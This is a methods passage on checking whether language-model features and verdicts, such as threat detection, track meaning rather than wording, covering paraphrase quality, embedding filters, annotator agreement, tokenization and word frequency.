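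The validation sets also need all four cells. A feature for violent vocabulary in general might respond to "strangle" and "poison" whether or not the message is a threat, and it would pass a test that contained only threats. A harmless message such as "these shoes are strangling my feet" would expose it. It also makes sense to reserve some scenes and sentence patterns for validation, because a feature could be responding to "I will" and "you" instead of a violent word.

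In the first version of their study, Jing and colleagues selected candidate features using the same sentences on which they then calculated the FRC. If those sentences happened to favor certain words, a feature that responds to those words could have been selected and then scored high. This is a bigger concern than chance, since each phenomenon had about 80 sentences and as many controls.

Zhang and colleagues kept the two stages separate. For their main experiment, they used 45 development pairs to choose a group of six features from 177 proposals, then evaluated it on new words. They later ran a second check on Llama-3.1-8B, with new sentences and an analysis fixed before any measurement. This check tested whether one way of equalising the strength of interventions still reproduced a reference effect more closely than another. Its advantage was 0.142 logits on the earlier sentences and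 0.160 on the new ones, with a 95% interval from 0.131 to 0.191.

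## Writing rewrites and checking that they keep the meaning

No rewrite keeps every aspect of a text, so the first step is to decide which aspects have to stay the same for the verdict being tested. If a model decides whether "I will kill you tonight" is a threat, a rewrite has to keep who threatens whom, with what harm and how firmly. "I might kill you tonight" is less firm, and "You will kill me tonight" swaps the roles. Changing "tonight" to "this week" doesn't matter for a yes/no verdict, but it does if the model rates how quickly a moderator should act.

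Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, gave the people who checked his paraphrases a list of criteria that works for most factual sentences. A rewrite fails if it flips a negation, reverses a comparison, swaps subject and object, or changes a number, a name, the tense or the modality ("may" to "will"). Differences in wording, word order and style are fine. But the list omits blame and emotional force, and it allows mild shifts in formality. Someone who studies verdicts about threats, insults or politeness would have to add checks for these.

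### What near-synonyms change

Linguists mostly agree that exact synonyms hardly exist. *The power of context* (2026) quotes the view that even words for the same thing "present different perspectives on a situation". *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* (Edmonds and Hirst, 2002) sorted the differences into four kinds, which *Corpus Statistics Approaches to Discriminating Among Near Synonyms* illustrates with the words below. For each difference, the last column adds a verdict that it could reasonably change.

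| Kind of difference | Example | Verdict it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Which words and structures it combines with | "die", "pass away" | Whether a sentence sounds natural |
| Style | "house", "habitation" | How formal a text is |
| Expressed attitude | "skinny", "slim" | Whether a description is insulting |
| Literal meaning | "error", "blunder", "mistake" | How serious a failure was |

"Killed" and "murdered" differ in literal meaning. After several web summaries said that the journalist Jamal Khashoggi had been murdered, Memmott (2018), in *Don't Declare Murder Or Imply Guilt*, told staff at the American broadcaster NPR to write "killed" instead. He cited the Associated Press rule that murder is malicious and premeditated, and that journalists should use the word only after a conviction. "Murdered" therefore adds blame and states as fact something a court may not have decided. "Slain"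 differs from "killed" mainly in register, the kind of setting a word belongs to. The Associated Press dropped "slain" in 2024 because only journalists use it (Poynter, 2024).

Suppose a model has to decide whether a news report accuses someone of a crime, and its log-odds of "yes" rise when "killed" is replaced with "murdered". That is a correct response to a change in meaning. If the question were whether anyone died, the same rise would be a mistake, because both words imply a death.

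Grammar can shift blame too. In *Dead or Murdered?*, Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to rate sentences from Italian news reports about men who killed women. On a scale from 0 to 5, the focus on the murderer averaged 3.90 for active sentences with verbs of killing ("he killed her") and 1.95 for passive ones ("she was killed"). The two groups contained different sentences about different cases, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of making a given sentence passive. Still, it is large enough to raise doubts about a switch that many people would treat as a safe paraphrase. The survey put "killed" and "murdered" in the same group, so it can't show whether choosing one over the other matters. In *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, Minnema, Lai and colleagues had models rewrite such reports to change how much blame falls on the perpetrator.

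It is therefore better to compare the change in the model's verdict with the change in people's ratings, because zero isn't always the right target. In an invented example, people rate the severity of an incident at 3.2 with "killed" and 3.8 with "murdered", while the model's expected rating goes from 3.1 to 3.9. The model's rating rises by 0.8 and people's by 0.6, so only the difference of 0.2 looks like an overreaction to the word.

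Replacing "murdered" with "killed" changes both the word and the meaning, so a feature that is active on "He murdered her" but not on "He killed her" could be a lexical feature for "murder" or a semantic feature for premeditated killing. One way to find out is to test a sentence that expresses premeditation without the word "murder", such as "He planned her death for weeks and then killed her". The feature should be active on that sentence only if it represents premeditated killing.

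### Writing by hand or with a model

Writing by hand gives the most control, especially when only one word may change. But it is slow, and one writer's habits can affect every item. Most researchers who need hundreds of full paraphrases now generate them with a language model.

Karne instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to use different vocabulary and sentence structure, stay within 30% of the original length, and keep names, numbers and technical terms unchanged. The instructions also prohibited small changes in strength, such as replacing "sometimes" with "often" or "outbreak" with "epidemic". Rules like these are worth copying, because a paraphraser that has to use a different word will easily pick a stronger one.

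A bigger problem is that paraphrases from a model tend to share a style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites evidence that even prompts for "minimal edits" or grammar corrections push texts toward formal, impersonal language, with much less first person. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared revisions of the same essay drafts by people and by three models. People made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger ones, mostly in the same direction.

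If people wrote all the originals and a model wrote all the rewrites, every pair also compares human prose with model prose. A feature for formal writing would change in nearly every pair, however many pairs there are. This is a particular problem for threats, because "I will kill you" gets much of its force from the first person, and a version like "Your death will occur this evening" reads like an impersonal notice.

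The simplest fix is to have the model write both versions, so that they share its style. Another is to use some rewrites by people and some by two or three different models, and check whether the result holds for each source. The same writers should produce the texts in all four cells of the design. Otherwise, a feature that detects one writer's style could be mistaken for a feature that detects threats.

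### Filtering by embedding similarity

The usual automatic check is to turn both texts into vectors with an embedding model, a network trained to give similar texts similar vectors, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The researcher sets a cutoff, often around 0.8, and rejects any rewrite that scores below it. Karne used the embedding model LaBSE with a cutoff of 0.80.

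Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all of its words. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested an embedding-similarity filter used in a software system to catch rewrites that changed an instruction. It caught 0 of 56. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and it scored 0.96. The filter's cutoff was 0.60, but all 56 rewrites scored at least 0.83, so they would also have passed a cutoff of 0.80 with that embedding model.

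*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an even odder example from another embedding model. Negating a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.98 to the original, higher than the 0.96 from changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in the same sentence.

Embeddings contain some information about meaning, but wording tends to obscure it. Frias measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, where 0.5 is chance. When the unfaithful rewrites kept most of the original words and the faithful ones replaced most of them, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every unfaithful rewrite scored higher than every faithful one. When both kinds shared the same proportion of words with the original, the two best embedding models reached between 0.79 and 0.90. The tests used only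 ten pairs of each kind per task, all labelled by one person, but it is hard to dispute that shared wording can outweigh meaning in these scores.

Tuning the similarity cutoff has limited benefit. *SPARTA* (2025) searched for the best cutoff on pairs that people had labelled as paraphrases or not, and the top two, 0.8 and 0.825, gave an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.749. The best cutoff also depends on the texts and the embedding model, so 0.8 isn't a general standard.

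In Karne's own data, all 900 English, Russian and Serbian paraphrases had passed the LaBSE filter, but native speakers then judged that 95 of them changed the meaning.

Filtering paraphrases by similarity score can also make features look more stable under paraphrase than they are. About a third of the English paraphrases (97 of 300) needed more than one attempt to pass the filter. Some of the rejected attempts were presumably bad, but others may have been good paraphrases with very different words. Removing those leaves rewrites that stay close to the original wording. It is safer to have a person review rewrites with low similarity scores than to discard them.

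### Asking people about meaning and naturalness

Karne recruited two native speakers for each language. Each judged 200 of the 300 sentence pairs, so the two had 100 pairs in common. For each pair, they answered yes or no to whether the paraphrase makes the same claim as the original and whether it reads like something a native speaker could have written. If either answer was no, they wrote a correction.

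It is worth keeping these questions apart. A clumsy sentence can have the right meaning and still activate features for ungrammatical or translated text, which a researcher might mistake for an effect of the new vocabulary. The results also differed a lot by language:

| Language | Accepted unchanged | Corrected for meaning only | Corrected for naturalness only | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
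| English | 96.0% | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Russian | 90.7% | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Serbian | 70.7% | 57 | 14 | 17 |

Most corrections were small, with a median of one to three words. But almost a quarter of the Serbian paraphrases had a problem with meaning, which a researcher who relied on the filter and couldn't read Serbian would have missed.

How far did the two judges agree? For Russian, they made the same decision on 89 of the 100 shared items. That sounds good, but both accepted nearly everything, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each judge flagged about 7.5% of the items on average, so two people flagging at random would agree about 0.925² + 0.075² = 86.1% of the time:

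κ = (0.89 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861) ≈ 0.21

This is a poor score. Karne prefers another measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.075 × 0.925, or about 14%, and gives the same judgments a score of 0.87. Kappa is known to understate agreement when nearly all items get the same answer, but AC1 can overstate agreement on the items that matter. The raw counts are more informative than either score. At least one judge flagged 13 of the Russian items, and both flagged only 2 of them.

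One judge isn't enough. In Serbian, 37 of the 100 items with two judges needed a correction, compared with 51 of the 200 items with one judge. If the two groups were equally good at the start, a second judge would have flagged about 23 more of those 200 items.

The people who judge the texts should also not know what the researcher hopes to find. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a moral standard, in another standard such as etiquette or prudence, or in a quality unrelated to conduct. Five annotators judged 242 pairs without knowing that the pairs were divided into these groups. They chose the better phrase in each pair and rated how much the difference was a matter of morality, manners and so on.

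This is a better model for a study of verdicts than asking whether two texts mean the same thing. For the threat example, annotators would see messages from all four cells one at a time, in random order, and say whether each is a threat and how serious it is. If a rewrite of a threat gets a clearly lower rating, it has lost something that matters to the verdict, even if it keeps every factual detail.

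### Settling disagreements by a rule

Judges will disagree about some items, and a researcher who settles these cases one by one could favor the hypothesis without noticing. Setting a rule for disagreements before seeing any judgments prevents this.

Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five annotators picked the intended better version and at least four saw the intended kind of standard. The median moral rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, also had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the others. This left 227 of the 242 pairs. (With these pairs, Liga and colleagues found that the supposedly moral SAE features they had located responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt, and much less to what the phrase was about.)

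Karne's rule was to correct items instead of dropping them. If neither judge objected, the paraphrase stayed. If one objected, that judge's correction replaced it. If both objected and wrote different corrections, the choice depended on whether the sentence's number in the source collection was even or odd. The advantage of this seemingly arbitrary method is that the number can't depend on which correction would give a nicer result.

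Dropping disputed items leaves only the clear cases, so the findings may not hold for borderline threats, which are the hardest to moderate. Correcting items keeps them all but mixes human edits into text written by a model. Karne checked for this by comparing accepted and corrected paraphrases. The features he followed were inactive on 9.6% of the accepted English paraphrases and 10.3% of the corrected ones. That difference is negligible, but only 12 English sentences had corrections.

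### The same sentences in three languages and two scripts

Karne built these paraphrases to find out how much of a model's set of active features depends on meaning. Serbian is useful for this because Serbs write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a simple program can convert one to the other without changing any words.

The 300 sentences came from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated news, educational and travel texts. Each appeared in English, Russian, and Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Each version was paired with a paraphrase and with a random unrelated sentence in the same language and script whose length differed by at most three words, for a total of 3,600 texts. Karne ran them through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. The SAEs had 16,384 features per layer, and roughly 20 of them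 were active on a given text.

The similarity measure was the Jaccard overlap, averaged over the model's 62 layers. If two texts each have *n* active features and share *s* of them, the overlap is J = s / (2n − s), so s = 2nJ / (1 + J). The last column uses this formula to convert each result into the number of features two texts would share if each had 20 active features.

| Comparison | What differs | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 20 |
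|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Script | 0.73 | 17 |
| English original and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 15 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | 13 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 11 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and the meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

The most important comparison is between the last two rows. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase have almost no tokens in common, yet they share about three times as many features as unrelated sentences do. The overlap reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Features that only detect particular English words can't explain this. The order of the effects was similar in two smaller Gemma models, and the main pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, with lower values.

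The 0.63 for English paraphrases is harder to interpret because Karne compares it with a perfect overlap of 1, not with unrelated English sentences. An earlier and smaller study, Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), made that comparison. It used 30 sets of sentences, comparable token counts across scripts, and different SAEs. The overlap was about 0.54 for paraphrases and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the same language and script, so a fair amount of the overlap between paraphrases probably comes from the shared language and script.

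Karne's experiment had no pairs of sentences with nearly the same words and opposite meanings. The judges' instructions included one such example, "The committee voted to reject the budget on Tuesday", as a failed paraphrase of a sentence in which the committee approved it. The random partners in the experiment differ from the originals in topic as well as in meaning, so a feature for budgets or committees would do very well in all these comparisons. The overlap of 0.39 is good evidence that many features aren't tied to a language or to particular words, but it is much weaker evidence that they track what a sentence claims, which a verdict often depends on.

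### Following individual features

We also can't tell much about any one feature from the overlap between sets. If two paraphrases share 15 of 20 features, 15 features might always stay active after rewording and 5 might never do so, or each might stay active three times out of four. The threat feature could be among those that switch off.

Karne therefore followed single features at four layers. To qualify for a sentence, a feature had to be active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and its automatic label had to describe content, such as "Olympic athletes", rather than spelling, formatting or a language. Karne then counted how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. This miss rate is one minus the survival rate.

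| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Serbian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% |

In English, features in deeper layers stayed active after paraphrasing more often. They were also more selective. At layer 53 they were inactive on 94.5% of unrelated English sentences, compared with 78.3% at layer 16. In Serbian, the misses became more common with depth. These figures come from the professional translations, so the poor quality of the Serbian paraphrases can't explain them. The Cyrillic and Latin sentences are the same letter for letter, so meaning can't explain why Cyrillic did worse. Karne suspects the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training, which is plausible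 but untested.

The 7% to 15% chance of switching off when someone rewords an English sentence applies to features that had already stayed active through a translation into Russian and a change of wording. These features were unusually robust, so the range doesn't describe a typical feature. The overlap of 0.63 allows a rough estimate for all active features. If both texts have equally many, 2 × 0.63 / 1.63, or about 77%, stay active after an English paraphrase and about 23% switch off. The average for the preselected features was 10%. Selection therefore probably removed about half of the misses, although the two figures cover different sets of layers.

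Selection also makes Serbian look worse than English and Russian, because only those two languages were used to choose the features. Karne therefore treats the size of the gap between languages as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts isn't affected, since neither script was used in the selection.

Reading only the last token matters just as much, because in most of these sentences that token is a full stop. A feature for the word "kill" would typically be active at "kill", in the middle of the sentence, so it would not be counted. The method therefore mostly picks up features that reflect the sentence as a whole and misses many of the lexical features that a paraphrase would switch off. Karne tried two alternatives. Averaging over all tokens kept the same order of effects but was erratic across layers, and taking each feature's maximum pushed nearly every overlap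 close to 1. Only the last token clearly separated the related texts from the unrelated ones. That is a sensible reason to prefer it, but it also means that the choice depended on how clear the results looked.

A miss doesn't always mean that a feature failed to respond to the concept in its label. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners, but inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version. This counted as a miss, although the feature had probably responded to something other than emergency preparedness in the first two versions.

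### Why a small GPT-2 study found the opposite

*a black box made less opaque part 2*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, seems to contradict this. It tested GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, on 241 sets of matched texts such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The sets covered seven categories, including math, Python code and social media posts. For each category and form, the author picked the five most specific features. The lists for different forms of the same category had a mean overlap of only 0.13, and the author concludes that such specialist features respond mainly to the form of a text.

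Two lists of five that share one feature have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, so the lists shared only about one feature on average.

The way the author chose the features explains much of this. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a draft of the first part of the series, started with the five features that had the highest peak activity on a category. Each feature then gained one point for every text in the category on which its activity exceeded 5, and lost one for every such text outside it. This procedure favors features that react strongly to a distinctive symbol. The best math feature was active on +, =, ^ and /, whatever the context. It would be surprising if that feature also responded specifically to "Eight minus three", which has no symbols in it.

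Listing only the top five features also exaggerates differences between forms. A feature that ranks fourth on one form and sixth on another is missing from the second list even though it is active on both. Features compete for places in a similar way in a TopK SAE. Karne counted every active feature, so a change in rank alone made no difference.

The post's author also compared the activity of all 24,576 features instead of only the top five. Cosine similarity was 0.50 between texts from the same category but in different forms, and 0.14 between texts from different categories. This shows that features outside the top five carry information about the topic, but not that they carry the meaning of a particular text, since "8-3" and "five times three" belong to the same category and have different answers.

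*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a follow-up that ran the same texts through Gemma 2 9B, gives the clearest evidence that the choice of features matters. The specialist features had an overlap of 0.18 between forms, but the 20 most active features, chosen regardless of specificity, had an overlap of 60%. One could cite the first number as evidence that the model's features follow wording, or the second as evidence that they follow meaning.

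The second argument would be weak, though, because many of the shared features may be active on almost every text. In this model, between 7% and 38% of all features were active on any given text, and even texts on different topics had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more. In GPT-2 small, where only about 1% of features were active on a text, the top 20 features had an overlap of just 19%.

Karne selected features that had stayed active through one change of wording and found that they usually stay active through another. The LessWrong author selected features that were specific to one form and found that they rarely appear in the next. Both results can be true of the same model. To learn how a typical threat feature behaves, one would have to choose features without looking at the rewrites, for instance by their meaning effect on a separate group of messages, and then check which of them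 stay active in the rewrites.

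## Matching token count and word frequency

Replacing a word with a synonym can also change the token count and the word's frequency. Suppose a feature is active on "I will kill you tonight" and inactive on "I will slaughter you tonight". The feature seems to respond to the wording, since the meaning has hardly changed. But if the tokenizer has a single token for "kill" and splits "slaughter" into "sl", "aught" and "er", the first message has five tokens and the second has seven. "Slaughter" is also a rarer word, so it appeared less often in the model's training data. Either difference could switch off a feature that tracks threats.

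Rare words usually take more tokens, because tokenizers reserve most of their tokens for frequent strings. But rarity and token count cause different errors, and a test that controls for one can still have errors from the other.

### When a tokenizer splits a word

Most chat models process text from left to right, so the vector at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. At "sl", the word could still be "slaughter" or "sleep". The whole word is available only at "er", so that is the first token where a feature for killing can be reliably active. A researcher who looks at the third token of both messages compares "kill" with "sl" and will probably conclude that the feature is inactive for "slaughter".

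Unusual spelling, like unusual vocabulary, can split a word into more tokens. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, note that "doing" may be one token while "doin" may become "do" and "in". They trained BERT models with different tokenizers and found that the best tokenizer for tasks about meaning differed from the best one for tasks about form, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. Real threats on social media contain many unusual spellings, so token counts can vary even when a researcher never swaps in a rare word.

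In *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, Antall and Saha (2026) trained models to find names in Amharic text, labelling each word from either its first piece or the average of all its pieces. In small models trained from scratch, this choice moved the F1 score by up to 13.4 points, enough to reverse which tokenizer looked better. In two pretrained models, it moved the score by less than one point. The choice may matter more in left-to-right models, because both pretrained models were encoders, which read in both directions and so can include information about the rest of a word in its first piece.

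An obvious way around the problem is to combine a feature's activity over the whole message. Unfortunately, every way of combining it has trouble with length. In this invented example, the feature has an activity of 6 at the token that completes the violent word and zero everywhere else:

| Way of combining | "Kill", five tokens | "Slaughter", seven tokens | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | Extra tokens give more chances for a stray activation |
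| Sum | 6 | 6 | Stray activations add up |
| Mean | 1.2 | 0.86 | Extra tokens dilute the activity |
| Last token only | 0 | 0 | Misses features that are active only at the word |

The mean falls by more than a quarter although the feature responded to both words in the same way.

The trouble with the maximum is easiest to see with a feature that has nothing to do with the message. If it has a chance *p* of being active on any one token, and tokens are independent, its chance of being active on at least one of *n* tokens is:

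1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a feature activates on any given token with probability p = 5%, it activates at least once in a three-token word 14.3% of the time. This assumes the tokens of a word are independent, which they aren't, so the true increase is probably smaller. Still, a feature may seem to respond to both a word and its synonym only because the synonym has more tokens. Most SAE features activate much less often than this, but there are a lot of them. With 16,384 features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens, about 16 would be active by chance on one token, and about 49 would be active on at least one of three tokens.

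Splitting also breaks activation patching when a researcher copies values position by position. The fourth token is "you" in the first message and "aught" in the second, so the patch would replace information about a pronoun with information about a fragment of a verb. Any change in the verdict would be hard to interpret.

Right alignment, which means counting from the end, pairs "you" with "you" and "tonight" with "tonight". The words before the swap still need left alignment. The swapped words have no perfect match, but pairing "kill" with "er" is sensible because the model has processed the complete word by that token in both messages. Even with right alignment, "tonight" is the fifth token in one message and the seventh in the other, and a model's activations depend partly on position.

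Longer prompts may differ in several places. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, label spans of tokens that have the same role in every example, such as the subject of a sentence, and align the spans. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) aligns headings that appear in every prompt and matches the positions between them in proportion to the section's length. If a section runs from token 20 to 24 in one prompt and from 20 to 28 in the other, token 22 corresponds to token 24. This puts the patch in the right section, but not necessarily on the right word.

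### The effect of splitting alone

Comparing words that have their own token with words that are split doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because words with their own token are more frequent and the model handles them better anyway. A single model also can't be used to compare the same word with and without its own token, because it was trained on only one version.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) avoided both obstacles in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. The most common type of tokenizer, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a preset size, such as 32,000. With that cutoff, the 31,990th and 32,010th strings in merge order are almost equally frequent, but the first gets its own token and the second remains split into two.

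This allows a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at an arbitrary cutoff. The researchers continued the list past the cutoff and took a window of 5,000 strings around it. They then fitted:

average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ · W

Here *f* is a smooth trend over the ranking that accounts for the gradual effect of frequency. W is 1 for strings with their own token and 0 for the rest, so ψ is the jump at the cutoff. For a perfect language model, ψ would be zero, because the probability of a string wouldn't depend on how the tokenizer splits it.

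In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for strings just outside it. This difference of 2.88 means the model gave a string about 17 times more probability when it had its own token. In models with 340 and 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. More training didn't remove the effect. In the small model, it dropped early and then slowly grew again.

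This is strong evidence that splitting has an effect of its own, since frequency hardly differs across the cutoff. It is weaker evidence about verdicts, because all the models were tiny by current standards and Lesci and colleagues measured how readily a model produces a string, not how it judges a text containing that string. A model could be unlikely to produce "slaughter" and still interpret it correctly.

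The result applies directly when the verdict is a probability. If a researcher compares the log-odds of the answers "threat" and "harmless", and the tokenizer splits only one of them, that answer is at a disadvantage. Single-token answers, such as "Yes" and "No", are best.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens can overcorrect for length and favor words split into more tokens. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tested it on singular verbs with two tokens and plural forms with one. After the early stages of training, the singular always had the higher average, regardless of which form was grammatical, probably because the second piece of a word is easy to predict once the model has seen the first. Suppose the two pieces have log-probabilities of −8 and −0.5, and the one-token word has −6. The split word then has a lower total (−8.5) but a higher mean (−4.25)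 than the one-token word.

### What word frequency adds

Researchers usually measure word frequency on the Zipf scale, which is logarithmic. A word with a Zipf value of 3 occurs about once per million words, and each additional point means ten times as often. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, used this scale to rebuild a well-known set of grammatical minimal pairs with common, rare and very rare words. They kept the 67 sentence patterns of the original and generated 1,000 pairs per pattern in each of three frequency bands:

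| Band | Zipf range | Occurrences per million words | Words per sentence | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.5–5.5 | 3 to 316 | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| Rare | 2.4–3.2 | 0.25 to 1.6 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| Very rare | 1.2–2.2 | 0.016 to 0.16 | 7.9 | 14.0 |

The sentences have nearly the same number of words, but those with very rare words have 44% more tokens. If a feature is active on a random 5% of tokens, the extra tokens alone would raise its chance of activating at least once in a sentence from 39% to 51%. Matching sentence length therefore requires counting tokens with the tokenizer, not just counting words.

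Rarity would matter even if every word were a single token. A model adjusts a token's vector when the token occurs in training, so a rare token may have a poor vector. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) lists this among the problems of having a large vocabulary for the amount of training data. When a rare word is split into several tokens, each token may be well learned, but the tokens have seldom occurred together in training.

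Rare words also make sentences sound odd. White and Arase asked three native speakers to rate the naturalness of grammatical sentences from 1 to 5. In the patterns where models did worse on rare words, the average rating fell from 3.28 for common words to 2.27 for very rare ones. Swapping a word for a synonym can therefore change how familiar and natural a message sounds, as well as its wording. If a feature activates when "slay" replaces "kill", it might be detecting old-fashioned language.

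Word frequency is easy to confuse with feature frequency, which is the share of tokens or texts on which a feature is active. "You", "live" and "morning" are all common words, but a feature that responds to the threat in "you won't live to see the morning" may rarely be active. A feature for formal language could be common because it is active on thousands of different rare words. Choosing synonyms of equal frequency doesn't equalise how often features are active, so a study that compares features has to record their activation rates separately.

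### Familiar wording and the verdict

In White and Arase's grammar test, word frequency affected the probability models assigned to sentences more clearly than it affected their grammaticality judgments. The log-probability per word fell by 2.58 on average from the most common to the rarest words. White and Arase also asked the models whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and counted a pair as correct if the grammatical sentence got the higher probability of "Yes". Accuracy fell by only 1.2 to 4.5 percentage points, excluding one model that was near chance from the start.

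These two results are consistent because both sentences in a pair are equally rare, so any effect that rarity has on both cancels out. The effect doesn't cancel out when the model judges a single sentence, so a researcher who compares a common sentence with its rare paraphrase could see a much larger change.

The effect also varied widely between patterns, despite the small average. For one type of passive, accuracy fell from 91% to 76%. A typical pair was "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced", and only someone who knows the verb "flounce" can see that the second is wrong. Rare words made little difference, or even helped, where the answer depends on a visible ending, as in subject-verb agreement. The common version sometimes contained a distracting phrase that sounded right, which the rare version lacked.

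Some of the decline reflects bad test items, since people's accuracy on the same patterns also fell, from 97.7% to 87.7% on the pairs they felt able to decide. When White and Arase kept only pairs that at least two of the three people had answered correctly, the models' drop on these patterns shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

*LongTail-Swap* (2025), which also uses minimal pairs, reports a much sharper decline from frequent to rare words, possibly because it measures frequency in the model's own training data, whereas White and Arase had to use a public word list. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models assign higher probability to sentences describing possible events than to sentences describing impossible ones. Models did better when the word that made the event possible was frequent, and worse when the word that made it impossible was frequent, as one would expect if frequent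 words raised a sentence's probability regardless of its meaning.

Paraphrases provide more direct evidence. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each school maths problem ten times in more common wording and ten times in less common wording, then took the most and least frequent versions. They kept the 738 pairs that all three annotators agreed kept the meaning of the original. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the common versions and 63.6% of the rare ones. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had similar gaps.

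An eight-point gap between texts with the same meaning is large. But the instructions asked for "less common, more complex words", so the rare versions were probably harder to read in other ways too. The two groups had similar word counts, but the grammar test shows that token counts can still differ. The gap was also measured on problem solving, which isn't the same task as judging a text.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four open families judge pairs of answers written by models from the same four families. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from judges of other families. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, with about twice as much probability per token.

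Awuni and colleagues then added predictability to a regression that controlled for quality, length and style. The coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, and predictability itself strongly predicted support. So judges do seem to favor text they find familiar. The researchers call the 61% descriptive and not causal, since an unmeasured property of the answers could make them both more predictable and more appealing.

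Predictability doesn't fully explain judges' preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied judges that had to choose between an English answer and one in another language. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a judge that compared English and Chinese answers, the difference in log perplexity had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, so it accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Even when perplexity was equal, the judge tended to prefer the English answer.

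None of these studies isolates the effect of word frequency on verdicts about meaning. Together they make it likely that a rare synonym can shift a verdict somewhat even when the meaning stays the same, so a test has to allow for this effect.

### Choosing better pairs

The simplest precaution is to run every candidate synonym through the tokenizer and keep only those that are single tokens. The words need to be checked in context, because "kill", "Kill" and "kill" after a space can all have different tokens. This leaves mostly common words, so the test could miss a feature that responds to "murder" and "destroy" but not to "slaughter". A list made for one model may also be useless for a model with a different tokenizer.

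Requiring pairs to have equal length is less restrictive, since only the totals have to agree, but it still discards many pairs. When White and Arase matched common and very rare items to within one token, they kept about a third of the pairs, and exact matching kept 20.7%. Accuracy, measured by sentence probability, dropped by an average of 1.5 points before matching, 2.4 with the looser rule and 2.7 with the exact one, so length can't explain the drop. But matching had selected unusually long common sentences and unusually short rare ones, so the researchers treat this as a check rather than a better estimate. Equal totals also don't guarantee that the tokens line up. If the verb gains a token and a later noun loses one, everything between them is shifted by one position.

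Frequency can be handled in a similar way, by requiring both words to fall in the same narrow band of the Zipf scale. Half a point would allow one word to be about three times as common as the other. This rules out many of the most natural synonyms, and word lists have their own quirks:

- *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) used 429 rare English words, and the frequency list wordfreq gave six of them a value of zero. It also gives zero to invented words, so someone has to check by hand that a zero is a real word.
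- A list counts spellings and not senses. "Slay" has one value for killing dragons and for looking fabulous.
- For some sentence patterns, White and Arase found too few suitable verbs and used the nearest available ones. In the worst cases none of the crucial words on one side fell in the intended band.

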